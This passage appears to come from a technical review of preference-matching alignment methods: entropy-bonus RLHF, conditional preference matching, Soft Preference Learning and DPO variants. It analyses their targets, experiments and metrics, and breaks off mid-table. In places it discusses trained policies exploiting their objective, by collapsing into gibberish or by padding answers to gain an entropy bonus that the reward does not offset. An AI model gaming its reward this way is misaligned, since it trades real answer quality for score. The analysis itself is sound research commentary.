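The perplexity was calculated from the trained model's own probabilities, so a value of 2,343.56 means that OPT-1.3B was choosing each token almost as if at random from more than 2,000 options. The entropy bonus rewards this randomness. Llama-2-7B failed differently. One of its samples repeats a sentence about bird migration almost word for word, and another contains the word "thank" hundreds of times in a row. Repetition has low entropy, so these samples do not look like draws from the objective's optimum. Unstable training or a reward model that overrates such text would be a more likely cause.

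The optimum would be worse because the entropy bonus favours random tokens over fluent text. OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, so a model that picks uniformly among them has an entropy of ln 50,272, or 10.8 nats, per token (a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). Over 100 tokens, the bonus is about 1,083. Fluent text with a perplexity of 7.24 has roughly 2 nats per token, or 198 over 100 tokens. To match the total for random tokens, fluent text would need an average reward about 885 higher, whereas a reward gap of 4.6 is enough to mean that 99% of people prefer one response to the other.

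Long strings also receive more of the total probability because there are more of them. If all rewards were equal and responses could have up to 100 tokens, 99.998% of the probability would go to strings of exactly 100 tokens. If responses have no length limit and rewards never fall below some minimum, the sum Σ e^r is infinite, so no preference-matching policy exists.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that the reward model may generalise badly to meaningless text. A better reward model would probably not solve the problem, because it would have to score gibberish hundreds of points lower, and training on pairwise data does little to push scores that low. Once a reward model predicts that nearly everyone will reject a string, lowering its score further barely changes the training loss. The fault lies in applying the Plackett–Luce model to all possible strings. This implies that a person who could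 choose from every string at once would almost always pick gibberish, because there is so much of it. To fix this, Xiao and colleagues apply the entropy bonus only to text that is plausible under the base model.

### Entropy as a safeguard against reward errors

In theory, an entropy bonus gives some protection against a faulty reward. Xiao and colleagues show that maximising reward plus entropy is equivalent to maximising the worst-case reward when an adversary can alter the rewards within a budget. The budget limits the sum of e^(reduction) over all responses, so the adversary can lower a few rewards a lot or many rewards a little. This gives poor protection against a reward model that overrates gibberish, because the model makes the same error on an enormous number of strings.

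In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) tested whether an entropy bonus can replace the KL penalty. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on a summarisation task. They divided the bonus by the response's length because longer responses have more total entropy. For a 50-token summary, a coefficient of 1 therefore gives entropy a weight of 0.02, so the experiment did not test preference matching.

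Training with a KL penalty worked well at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but models trained with the entropy bonus quickly over-optimised at that rate with every coefficient. At a tenth of that rate, the 1-billion-parameter model improved on its starting point, but it did about as well with no bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its starting point with any of six coefficients, even with the learning rate halved again. The largest model was stable at the lower rate.

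Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to what happens when a policy drifts from the base model. The KL penalty grows and pulls the policy back. The entropy bonus also grows but, as a reward, it encourages further drift. They tested this by reversing the sign of the entropy term, which stopped over-optimisation in the smallest model at the higher learning rate but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. They ran each setting once, on a single task, so the odd pattern across model sizes could be chance. The results are still good evidence against relying on entropy alone to keep a model's text sensible.

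An entropy objective can work better when the model learns from a fixed set of response pairs. Çağatan and Akgün repeat the DPO derivation with entropy in place of the KL penalty. With a weight of 1, the loss for each pair is

−log σ(log π(chosen) − log π(rejected))

Xiao and colleagues listed a DPO counterpart of their method as future work, and this loss has the required form. It sets the odds between responses in the dataset but does not reward the model for spreading probability over other strings. Adding a fixed margin and dividing each log-probability by the response's length turns it into SimPO, a popular method that needs no base model. Both changes move the optimum away from preference matching. Çağatan and Akgün think the fixed dataset and the margin provide some of the stability that a base model provides in other methods.

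### Counting wordings instead of opinions

Even among fluent responses, a preference-matching policy depends on how many ways each answer can be worded. Suppose people prefer coffee to tea 70:30, and the model can recommend coffee in one wording and tea in nine. If every wording keeps its original reward, the coffee response has a weight of 7 and each tea response has a weight of 3. The policy then matches people's preferences between any two responses. But the nine tea responses have a total weight of 27, so it recommends tea 79% of the time (27/34), even though people prefer coffee.

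Economists know this problem from the red-bus/blue-bus example, a standard objection to Luce's choice rule, which the Plackett–Luce model extends to rankings. A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. Under Luce's rule, the commuter would now drive only a third of the time, though a real commuter would have no reason to drive less.

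The rule goes wrong when some options are near copies of others, because it keeps the odds between any two options fixed, whatever other options are available. Replacing e^r with another g(r) would not help, since this property, independence of irrelevant alternatives, holds for any positive weight function, as *Follow the Winners* (2026) points out. That paper uses the Plackett–Luce model to rank batches of sampled outputs, where the property is an advantage because it keeps preferences consistent across batches.

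More labels would not correct the count either. Labellers usually compare two responses at a time, and someone who wants tea will pick any wording of it over coffee, so each pair of coffee and tea responses splits 70:30 no matter how many wordings exist. If people chose among all the responses at once, those who wanted tea would divide their votes among the ten wordings, and each would get about 3%.

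The standard objective avoids this problem because it uses the base model's total probability for each answer. If the base model recommends each drink half the time and β is 1, the target probability of recommending tea is 30%, whether the model has one way of phrasing that recommendation or nine.

The same reasoning applies to length. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, but the base model gives each long response a very low probability, which stops long answers from dominating in total. At 2 nats of entropy per token, ten extra tokens multiply the number of fluent wordings by about e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. A preference-matching policy would favour the longer answer by that factor even if people liked both equally. Limiting the policy to plausible text would remove the gibberish but leave this imbalance.

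Dropping the base model therefore replaces its bias towards what people often write with a bias towards opinions that can be worded in many ways. A uniform distribution over strings gives a long, qualified opinion more probability than a blunt one, for example. A neutral starting point would have to be uniform over opinions, and someone would first have to decide which strings express the same one. In the proposal by Dierking and colleagues, the developer takes on that task directly by specifying a mix of views.

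### Populations that one reward cannot describe

Preference matching also assumes that a single reward function describes a whole population's choices. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) instead models a population as a mixture of types, each with its own Plackett–Luce preferences. The mixture need not follow a Plackett–Luce model. Suppose half of all people have no preference among three drinks, while the other half choose the first over the second nine times in ten, and the second over the third equally often. Overall, the first drink then beats the second 70% of the time, and the second beats the third 70% of the time. A single reward function that fits both figures predicts that the first will beat the third 84% of the time, but the true figure is 74%.

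*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same research group, reports that nobody yet knows how to define preference matching for preferences that break the Bradley–Terry model. The paper studies Nash learning from human feedback, which treats alignment as a game between two policies. Each policy produces a response, and one policy's payoff is the share of people who prefer its response. The method can handle cyclical preferences, which no reward function can represent, but it does not preserve the proportions in people's preferences. In the drink example, the winning strategy is always to answer "tea", because a majority prefers it to each alternative.

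Shi and colleagues proved that no smooth transformation of these shares can guarantee a preference-matching policy, even when people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. They constructed two payoffs that do, but one requires the exact matching probabilities, including the sum Σ e^r, and the other requires the total number of possible responses. Neither the sum nor the total is available for text. The entropy bonus avoids this problem because Σ e^r enters its objective only as a constant.

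### When matching is desirable

Xiao and colleagues want preference matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on personal opinion. On a factual question, a preference-matching policy would copy the labellers' error rate. If 2% of labellers preferred a harmful answer to a refusal on a dangerous request, the policy would choose the harmful answer over the refusal 2% of the time.

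Preference matching can distinguish factual questions from matters of opinion only through the rewards, which would have to differ more between right and wrong answers than between opinions. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (2023) reports that reward models trained on rankings can lose this distinction. Late in training, they give the same distribution of rewards to very different prompts, from requests for a short story to narrow questions. A preference-matching policy trained on those rewards would spread its probability as widely over factual answers as over stories. A developer would probably have to sort the prompts first and apply the entropy bonus only to some of them.

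Even for opinions, matching may not serve individual users best. Suppose 60% of users want tea, 40% want coffee, and the model has no information about who wants which. Always suggesting tea satisfies 60% of users. A preference-matching policy suggests tea 60% of the time and coffee 40% of the time, whichever the user wants, so it satisfies only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues judge RLHF by a standard of this kind, distortion, which compares the average user's utility under the RLHF policy with the best achievable average. Earlier work had found that the gap can grow exponentially when users have different preferences. Oko and colleagues analyse a version of RLHF that caps the rewards, and call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in their subtitle. A policy can do well on this measure while ignoring minority answers, so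 choosing between the two standards is partly a value judgement.

The case for matching is stronger when the combined effect of many answers matters. A researcher who uses a model to simulate survey respondents needs the right proportions, and a model that gives millions of people the majority's answer could make public opinion more uniform. The restaurant chain is a less convincing example, because it would do better to ask the model to estimate the split than to sample recommendations and count them. A model could give that estimate correctly in one answer.

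Matching also requires vote shares that are worth reproducing. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* draws on sixty years of behavioural research to argue that people often answer questions without having a real opinion, or form a preference on the spot from contextual cues. These problems are widespread in value-laden judgements, which are also where Xiao and colleagues most want matching. A reported 60:40 split may therefore partly reflect the question's wording. But a preference-matching policy is less sensitive to such errors than a policy with a very small β. If a change of wording moves the split from 51:49 to 49:51, the preference-matching policy changes each answer's probability by two percentage points. With β = 0.001 and a base model that finds both answers equally likely, the standard target switches from almost always giving one answer to almost always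 giving the other.

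## Conditional preference matching: keeping the text readable

An entropy bonus with a weight of 1 makes a policy match people's preferences, but if the bonus applies to every possible string, the policy gives most of its probability to gibberish. Xiao and colleagues therefore bring back the base model, but use its probabilities only to determine which responses count as plausible. The policy has to match preferences only among those responses. They call this conditional preference matching.

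### From a constraint to a penalty

For each prompt x, let M(x) be the set of plausible responses. Xiao and colleagues assume that the reward model reflects labellers' preferences well inside M(x), and they assume nothing about its scores elsewhere. Their first version of the objective maximises reward plus entropy on condition that every response outside M(x) has zero probability. Its optimum is the preference-matching policy with a shorter sum:

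π(y) = e^r(y) / Σ e^r(y′), where y and every y′ are in M(x)

In the drink example, if M(x) contains coffee and tea but not nonsense, the policy answers "coffee" 40% of the time and "tea" 60%, the same proportions in which people choose between them.

Nobody can train a language model this way, because the objective has a separate constraint for every implausible string. Xiao and colleagues therefore replace the constraints with a penalty. Responses in M(x) still receive the entropy bonus −log π(y), while responses outside it receive −log(π(y)/ε), where ε is a small positive number. The second expression equals −log π(y) + log ε, so implausible responses keep the bonus but incur a fixed penalty of −log ε. If ε is one in a million, the penalty is 13.8, three times the reward gap at which 99% of people prefer one response to the other.

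The optimum follows from the same rearrangement as before. Let w(y) be 1 for responses in M(x) and ε for the rest. The objective is then the average of r(y) + log w(y) − log π(y), and its only maximum is at

π_target(y) = w(y) · e^r(y) / Z

Two responses in M(x) have the same w, so the odds between them are e^(r₁ − r₂). Xiao and colleagues state as a theorem that the optimal policy matches preferences, conditional on the response being in M(x). The theorem holds for any value of ε and any choice of M(x), even a set of nonsense responses, so it can't be used to decide which responses to include.

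The formula also gives the probability that the policy leaves the plausible set. If S_in is the sum of e^r over M(x) and S_out is the sum over everything else, then

P(outside M) = ε · S_out / (S_in + ε · S_out)

This shrinks to zero as ε does, but S_out is enormous. OPT-1.3B's vocabulary allows about e^1083 strings of 100 tokens, of which only about e^200 are fluent text, assuming 2 nats of entropy per token. With similar rewards everywhere, ε would have to be far below e^−883 to make gibberish rare. Xiao and colleagues point out that a very small ε makes the optimisation harder. At ε = e^−883, a single sample from S_out would lower the policy's score by 883 points, far more than any difference in reward between two sensible answers.

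### Using the base model's probabilities

Xiao and colleagues take both M(x) and ε from the base model. A response is plausible if its base-model probability is at least κ, a threshold that the developer chooses. Outside the plausible set, ε is the base model's probability for that particular response. The policy then maximises the average of

- r(y) − log π(y), if π_ref(y) ≥ κ
- r(y) − log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), if π_ref(y) < κ

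The first line is pure preference matching and the second is the standard objective with β = 1. Both contain −log π(y), so they combine into

J(π) = E[r(y)] + H(π) + E[log π_ref(y) · 1(π_ref(y) < κ)]

where 1(…) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Entropy has a weight of 1 throughout. The threshold only determines whether a response also incurs a charge for being unlikely under the base model.

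Xiao and colleagues present ε = π_ref as a practical compromise that keeps the model reasonably close to its starting point. It also deals with the sheer number of strings. Uniformly random tokens from OPT's vocabulary earn an entropy bonus of 10.8 nats each. The base model's charge for those tokens averages at least 10.8 nats, because the cross-entropy from one distribution to another is never less than the first one's entropy. Random text therefore has no net advantage, however long it is. The probability of leaving M(x) becomes

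P(outside M) = Σ_out π_ref(y)·e^r(y) / (Σ_in e^r(y) + Σ_out π_ref(y)·e^r(y))

Since the base model's probabilities add up to one, the numerator can never exceed e raised to the highest reward.

Setting κ = 0 makes every response plausible and gives the unconditional method. With κ = 1, a response avoids the penalty only if the base model gives it with probability 1. The penalty would be zero in that case anyway, so the objective is the standard one with β = 1. The drink example shows what happens for values of κ between 0 and 1.

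| κ | Coffee | Tea | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure preference matching) | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 87% | 13% | 0.4% |
| 1 (standard objective, β = 1) | 85% | 14% | 0.5% |

With a threshold of 0.1, the policy matches people's preferences between the two drinks and almost never writes nonsense, as intended. At 0.3, tea falls outside the plausible set, and its share ends up slightly lower than under the standard objective. This is because the conditional objective still penalises tea for its low base-model probability (0.10) but removes the smaller penalty on coffee (0.89).

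A small change in the threshold κ can also have a large effect. Tea's base-model probability is exactly 0.10, so raising κ from 0.10 to 0.11 would cut its share from 60% to 13%. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their way of judging whether text is natural "appears somewhat arbitrary" and expect a more principled one to work better.

Preference collapse threatens answers that people like but the base model rarely gives. These are also the answers most likely to fall below the threshold, where the guarantee doesn't apply. Because probabilities add up to one, at most 1/κ responses can have a base-model probability of κ or more. That allows up to ten responses at κ = 0.1 and three at κ = 0.3. At κ = 0.5, it allows only one unless two tie at exactly 0.5, so there is usually no preference between responses left to match.

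### Whole responses or single tokens

Xiao and colleagues define the threshold κ for whole responses and test values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A long response almost never has a total probability that high. For a 256-token response to reach 0.1, its tokens would need a geometric mean probability of 0.991. At 1 nat of entropy per token, a typical response of that length has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹¹. Nearly every sampled response would therefore fall below the threshold, so training would be close to standard KL training at all three values.

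Only short stock replies could reach such a threshold. Suppose the base model answers a request with the same one-line apology 12% of the time, and every other reply is less likely than 10%. At κ = 0.1, the apology's weight rises from 0.12 to 1. If all rewards are equal, the apology then has a probability of 53% under the target. A threshold on whole responses should therefore have made the trained models' answers shorter. In the experiments, answers instead became much longer, and their length varied with κ.

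A threshold on each token's probability would fit these results far better, and it is the natural choice given the software. Xiao and colleagues built their experiments on DeepSpeed-Chat, an open-source framework for RLHF. CZH-THU's GitHub bug report, *Compute_rewards in PPO*, quotes the framework's reward function. For each token, the function subtracts the base model's log-probability from the policy's and multiplies the difference by a negative coefficient. It then adds the reward model's score, clipped to a fixed range, at the last token. A small edit could turn this into conditional preference matching by removing the base model's log-probability wherever the base model gives a token a probability of at least κ.

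The standard objective gives the same total penalty whether it is applied to tokens or whole responses, because the token penalties add up to the penalty for the whole response. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for another training library, likewise describes the penalty as β times the sum of per-token KL terms. A threshold applied to each token is not equivalent to the same threshold applied to the whole response, because every token can have a probability above 0.5 while the response has a probability close to zero.

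### How a per-token threshold changes the target

The theorem of Xiao and colleagues covers whole responses, and they do not derive the optimum for a threshold on tokens. The derivation below is an independent analysis that assumes their code works this way. Write π_ref(y_t) for the base model's probability of token t, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. Adding up the token terms gives

J(π) = E[r(y)] + H(π) + E[Σ log π_ref(y_t)]

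where the sum covers only the tokens with π_ref(y_t) < κ. The usual rearrangement then gives the target:

π_target(y) ∝ e^r(y) · ∏ π_ref(y_t), over the same tokens

Each response has a weight of e^r times the product of the base-model probabilities of its unlikely tokens, those below the threshold. Two responses appear in the right proportions only if the probabilities of their unlikely tokens have the same product, as when neither response has any. A response of a hundred tokens will usually contain several. If one response has an extra token with a base-model probability of 0.01, its weight falls by a factor of 100. Most pairs of long responses therefore keep a large part of the base model's bias.

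Suppose a response is one token from its end, every reward is zero, and the base model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the three possible tokens. The standard objective would leave these probabilities unchanged.

| Threshold | First token | Second token | Third token | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 1 (standard) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| κ = 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
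| κ = 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| κ = 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |

At κ = 0.5, only the first token is exempt from the penalty. Its weight rises from 0.6 to 1, while the others keep weights of 0.3 and 0.1, so the policy becomes less varied than the base model even though all three tokens have the same reward. At κ = 0.3, the first two tokens become equally likely and the third becomes less likely. All three are equally likely only at κ = 0.1, as preference matching requires when rewards are equal.

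### Why longer responses gain

The same weights show why answers might get longer. Before normalisation, they add up to 1 under the standard objective, 1.4 at κ = 0.5, 2.1 at κ = 0.3 and 3 at κ = 0.1. Removing a penalty can only increase the total. The totals multiply from step to step, so ten steps like this one would multiply the combined weight of all the continuations by about 29 at κ = 0.5, 1,700 at κ = 0.3 and 59,000 at κ = 0.1, but leave it unchanged under the standard objective.

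This can override a natural stopping point. Suppose an answer is complete and the base model would end it with probability 0.9. Suppose κ is 0.5 and any continuation would run for 20 more steps like the one above before reaching a length limit. Stopping has a weight of 1 and continuing has a weight of 0.1 × 1.4²⁰, or about 84, so the target policy would stop there only 1% of the time.

A per-token threshold can favour long answers. Under the standard objective, the KL term for a token is never positive on average, so a policy cannot gain from it by writing more. With the threshold, each step in the example adds about 0.34 to the objective at κ = 0.5, so a hundred such steps add 34. The reward model scores the response only once, and DeepSpeed-Chat's function clips that score, so the reward may be too small to outweigh this gain. The unconditional method favours long answers for the same reason,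 but much more strongly, because it exempts every token in the vocabulary from the penalty.

Measuring plausibility by the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities would keep M(x) from being almost empty, but it would still favour longer responses. Up to (1/κ)^L responses of L tokens can have a geometric mean of κ or more. If all of them count equally, apart from their rewards, longer responses still have more total probability.

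### The experiments

Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B on full-hh-rlhf, a version of the HH-RLHF preference dataset with 112,000 training examples and 12,500 test examples. They used 20% of the data for supervised fine-tuning, 40% for the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning. They gave each reward model the same architecture as the language model it scored, and stopped training it early to limit over-optimisation. For reinforcement learning, they used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. They ran the experiments on four A100 GPUs.

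They compared three thresholds with standard KL training at three values of β. Here β divides the reward, so a β of 0.1 makes the reward ten times larger for both methods.

Their main measure, preference-matching divergence, starts with two generated responses to a test prompt. The policy's share for the first response is its probability divided by the combined probability of the two:

p_policy(y₁) = π(y₁) / (π(y₁) + π(y₂))

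The reward model's share, p_reward(y₁), has the same form, with e^(r/β) in place of π. The divergence for the pair is KL(p_policy‖p_reward), and the final score is the average of this divergence over the test prompts. A score of zero would mean a perfect match.

| Model | β | Standard KL | κ = 0.5 | κ = 0.3 | κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.33 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.57 | 1.46 | 1.58 |
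| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.62 | 1.57 | 1.71 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.09 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 1.10 |

Conditional preference matching had the lower divergence in all 18 comparisons. Xiao and colleagues report an improvement of 29% to 41%, but these figures are the best results for each model. Divergence fell by 29% for Llama-2-7B, from 2.23 to 1.57, at β = 1 and κ = 0.3, and by 41% for OPT-1.3B, from 1.16 to 0.68, at β = 0.1 and κ = 0.5. At β = 0.1, the best improvement for Llama-2-7B was 13%. Across all settings, the improvement ranged from 7% to 41%.

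Scores at different β are not directly comparable, because p_reward, the standard of comparison, depends on r/β. At each value of β, the conditional method consistently does better, although the best threshold varies. Xiao and colleagues describe the results as robust to the choice of κ, but this is truer of the direction of the effect than of its size. For OPT-1.3B at β = 1, the improvement was 24% with κ = 0.5 and 7% with κ = 0.1.

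The standard method also hardly changed the models at β = 1. Llama-2-7B ended with a reported KL of 0.01 from the base model, and OPT-1.3B with 0.00. At that setting, conditional preference matching was therefore compared with something close to the model before reinforcement learning. In theory, β must be 1 if the reward is on the Bradley–Terry scale, so the setting was reasonable to test, but part of the improvement could come from conditional preference matching having changed the model at all.

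### What the divergence score measures

The scores are high in absolute terms. A policy that gave both responses in every pair equal probability would have a divergence of 0.22 for a pair that people split 80:20, and 0.51 for a 90:10 split. If the reward model's shares were spread evenly between 0 and 1, this policy would average about 0.31, which is better than every result in the table. The comparison is only approximate because the real shares are not spread evenly.

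A policy that gives nearly all the probability to one response in each pair, regardless of reward, would average 1.0 under the same assumption. The results fall on both sides of 1.0. One would expect such lopsided shares from the probabilities of whole responses, because an 80:20 preference corresponds to a difference of 1.39 in log-probability, but two responses of 100 tokens can easily differ by 20 or more. With shares this lopsided, the score depends almost entirely on whether the reward model gives the more likely response a higher reward.

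Length can affect the divergence without any change in how well the policy matches preferences. When two responses differ in length, the shorter one usually has the higher probability. If the reward model tends to favour the longer response, the policy's shares will often conflict with the reward model's, and the divergence will be high. For example, if the reward model gives the longer response a share of 73% and the policy gives the shorter one nearly all the probability, the divergence for the pair is about 1.31. If the policy gave nearly all the probability to the longer response instead, the divergence would be about 0.31.

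Average response lengths in the conditional runs ranged from 207 to 257 tokens, and most were close to 256, which looks like a generation limit. The standard runs averaged between 89 and 131. If each trained model generated its own pairs, many pairs from the conditional runs would have contained two responses of similar length, which would have largely removed this source of conflict. Comparing only pairs of equal length, or giving both methods the same fixed set of responses, would separate the two explanations. Xiao and colleagues leave the effect of length on rewards and preferences to future work.

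### Why entropy fell under an entropy bonus

The other measurements for Llama-2-7B at β = 1 show how the text changed as the threshold fell.

| Method | Length in tokens | Entropy | KL | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard KL | 108 | 1.05 | 0.01 | 4.82 |
| κ = 0.5 | 227 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 5.08 |
| κ = 0.3 | 254 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 5.64 |
| κ = 0.1 | 256 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 10.73 |

Entropy fell as the base model's penalty applied to less of the text, which is surprising because Penn DBEI describes preference matching as a way to align models while "preserving diversity of feedback". Xiao and colleagues suggest that the model concentrates on responses above the threshold. The analysis of single tokens supports a version of this. At κ = 0.5, a token just above the threshold takes probability from every token below it, which makes the choice less varied.

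That example doesn't match the training result for κ = 0.1. The policy in the example chose evenly among three tokens, but the trained model had its lowest entropy at this threshold. Entropy can fall at other choices. Suppose the base model gives one token a probability of 0.15 and 17 others 0.05 each. Thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 leave these probabilities unchanged. At κ = 0.1, the first token's weight rises to 1 while the others keep a combined weight of 0.85. Its probability rises from 15% to 54%, and the entropy falls from 2.83 to 1.99. A low threshold can therefore reduce variety where the base model was least certain, while increasing it where several tokens are above the threshold. The net effect depends on how often each kind of choice occurs, which can't be determined from the published averages.

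The table's figures also appear to be averages per token, although Xiao and colleagues define entropy and KL for whole responses. A total entropy of 1.05 over 108 tokens would mean the model gave almost the same response every time. Hugging Face's library instead logs a total as "entropy", summing the negative log-probabilities over all the tokens in a response and averaging the sums across responses.

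The objective also contains the total entropy, which seems to have increased. Multiplying average length by average entropy per token gives about 113 nats per response for the standard method and 201 for κ = 0.3. By this estimate, the policy obtained more of the entropy bonus by writing answers more than twice as long, while each token became more predictable. The estimate is rough because it multiplies two averages. For OPT-1.3B at β = 1 and κ = 0.1, the estimated total instead fell slightly, from 164 to 154. An incompletely trained policy, or one that began to repeat itself after finishing its answer, could also have low entropy per token.

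A user is more likely to notice the loss of variety in each sentence than a gain from extra length. Neither figure measures diversity of opinion. A model could give the same recommendation in every response and still have high total entropy because it words its explanation differently each time.

### Readability and the missing rewards

The base-model penalty keeps the text readable. With the unconditional objective, OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of more than 2,300. With a threshold κ of 0.3 or 0.5, its perplexity stayed between 6.8 and 7.9 at every β, compared with about 6.7 for standard training. A threshold of 0.1 was less reliable, giving perplexities of about 20 in two of OPT's three runs. Xiao and colleagues recommend a κ between 0.3 and 0.5 to best balance perplexity and preference matching.

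Their perplexity figures are hard to interpret alongside the entropies. The perplexity of a single response is e raised to the average of −log π per token, so it would normally rise and fall with entropy if both came from the same text, but here they moved in opposite directions. A few responses full of very unlikely tokens could raise the average perplexity without much effect on entropy. Xiao and colleagues may also have calculated perplexity on the test-set responses, in which case a higher perplexity would mean that the policy had become worse at predicting other writers' text while becoming more confident about its own.

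For Llama-2-7B at β = 1, cross-entropy to the base model (KL plus entropy) fell from 1.06 nats per token with standard training to 0.86 with κ = 0.3. The new text was therefore more predictable under the base model. This is good evidence that it is not random gibberish, but repetitive text would also have low cross-entropy. Answers that average 254 tokens under an apparent limit of 256 may also be cut off.

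Xiao and colleagues report neither the average reward nor any human ratings of the responses. A policy that matches preferences should earn less reward than one that always gives the majority's favourite answer, so a modest fall in reward would not indicate failure, but a large one would suggest that the policy had traded quality for the bonus from extra tokens. Without these figures, readers cannot tell whether the longer answers were better, worse or just padded.

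Survey questions with one-token answers would test the idea more cleanly. A threshold on the answer token would then be almost the same as a threshold on the whole response, the theorem would apply to every option above κ, and differences in length would not affect the score. An experimenter could compare the policy's probability for each option directly with the share of people who chose it. The choice of κ would still matter, because an option that 20% of people chose but the base model gave 5% of the time would fall outside M(x) at all three tested thresholds.

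## Soft Preference Learning: separate weights for diversity and closeness to the base model

Conditional preference matching penalises a response for being unlikely under the base model either in full or not at all. Soft Preference Learning (SPL), proposed by Slocum and colleagues, applies this penalty to every response but makes its strength adjustable. It splits the KL penalty into entropy and cross-entropy to the base model and gives each a separate weight.

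### Two weights and the target they produce

The SPL objective is

J(π) = E[r(y)] + η · H(π) − γ · (cross-entropy to the base model)

Here η sets the bonus for variety, and γ sets the charge for text that is unlikely under the base model. Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so the same rearrangement works as for the standard objective:

J(π) = −η · E[ log( π(y) / (π_ref(y)^(γ/η) · e^(r(y)/η)) ) ]

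Let Z be the sum of the denominator over all responses. Then J equals η·log Z − η·KL(π‖π_target), and its only maximum is at

π_target(y) = π_ref(y)^(γ/η) · e^(r(y)/η) / Z

Setting η = γ = β gives the standard target, and setting η = 1 and γ = 0 gives preference matching. SPL therefore changes the target distribution, and both of those objectives are special cases of it. The log-odds between two responses are

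log(π_target(y₁)/π_target(y₂)) = (γ/η) · log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r₁ − r₂)/η

In the standard objective, the coefficient on the base model's log-odds is always 1. A developer who raises β to stop magnifying small preferences still gets the base model's full leaning. With two weights, the developer can reduce both distortions. In the drink example, the targets are:

| η | γ | Coffee | Tea | Nonsense |
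|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 (standard, β = 0.1) | 13% | 87% | 0.0001% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 28% | 72% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 40% | 48% | 13% |
| 1 | 0 (preference matching) | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| 1 | 1 (standard, β = 1) | 85% | 14% | 0.5% |

Raising η from 0.1 to 1 with γ fixed at 0.1 brings the shares of coffee and tea responses close to people's preferences, but it also raises the share of nonsense responses from about one in 700,000 to one in eight. No choice of weights removes the base model's bias toward coffee while keeping its full bias toward English, because the same exponent, γ/η, applies to both.

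### What proportional representation means here

Suppose a share p of raters prefers one of two responses. Slocum and colleagues show that the target probability of that response is proportional to π_ref^(γ/η) · p^(1/η). At η = 1 this becomes π_ref^γ · p, which they describe as proportional representation, qualified in their formal statement as "weighted by a reference policy prior". The target probabilities match the raters' shares exactly only if γ is zero or the base model assigns both responses the same probability.

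The remaining bias is mild for short answers when γ is small. At γ = 0.1, the base model's odds of 8.9 to 1 for coffee shrink to 1.24 to 1, so tea gets 55% of the drink recommendations instead of 60%. The bias can still be large for long texts. If two responses differ by 20 in base-model log-probability, the same γ shifts their odds by a factor of e², or about 7.

A small γ/η also brings back the problem of favouring answers that have more wordings. Suppose, as before, that people prefer coffee 70:30, and that the base model recommends each drink half the time but has one wording for coffee and nine equally likely wordings for tea. With η = 1 and γ = 0.1, the target recommends tea 76% of the time. This is nearly as bad as the 79% under pure preference matching, whereas the standard objective with β = 1 gives 30%.

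### Training on preference pairs

Slocum and colleagues train with a version of DPO, which learns directly from labelled pairs. The original paper, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), describes its loss as a simple cross-entropy. To adapt it, solve the SPL target for the reward:

r(y) = η · log π_target(y) − γ · log π_ref(y) + η · log Z

As in DPO, log Z cancels, and replacing the target with the policy being trained gives the loss for a pair:

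−log σ( η · log(π(chosen)/π(rejected)) − γ · log(π_ref(chosen)/π_ref(rejected)) )

DPO uses β in both places, so the change takes one line of code. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024) independently derived the same loss in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* and called the method H-DPO. With γ = 0, the loss becomes the reference-free loss that Çağatan and Akgün obtained from an entropy bonus.

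Doubling η from a typical value of 0.1 still leaves a policy that almost always gives the majority's answer. If raters split 80:20 over two responses that the base model finds equally likely, the policy that minimises the average loss at η = 0.2 favours the majority's response by about a thousand to one.

The base-model term acts as a margin that differs from pair to pair. Çağatan and Akgün plotted its average over each training batch for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and found that it stayed within a fairly narrow range, which may explain why methods with a fixed margin work well. But a batch average can hide large differences between pairs, like those Yang and colleagues measured.

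### A temperature for whole responses

The SPL target is closely related to the standard one, since

π_ref^(γ/η) · e^(r/η) = (π_ref · e^(r/γ))^(γ/η)

The expression in brackets is the unnormalised standard target with β = γ. SPL raises each response's probability under that target to the power γ/η and then normalises. The ratio η/γ therefore acts as a temperature, flattening the distribution when above 1 and sharpening it when below 1.

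Developers normally apply temperature one token at a time, when sampling from a trained model. At temperature T, the software raises each next token's probability to the power 1/T, rescales the results to sum to one, and draws a token. Suppose a model's reply begins with "iced" 70% of the time and "hot" 30%. "Iced" is followed equally often by "coffee" and "tea", and "hot" is always followed by "chocolate".

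| Reply | Original | Token temperature 2 | Whole-response temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iced coffee | 35% | 30% | 34% |
| Iced tea | 35% | 30% | 34% |
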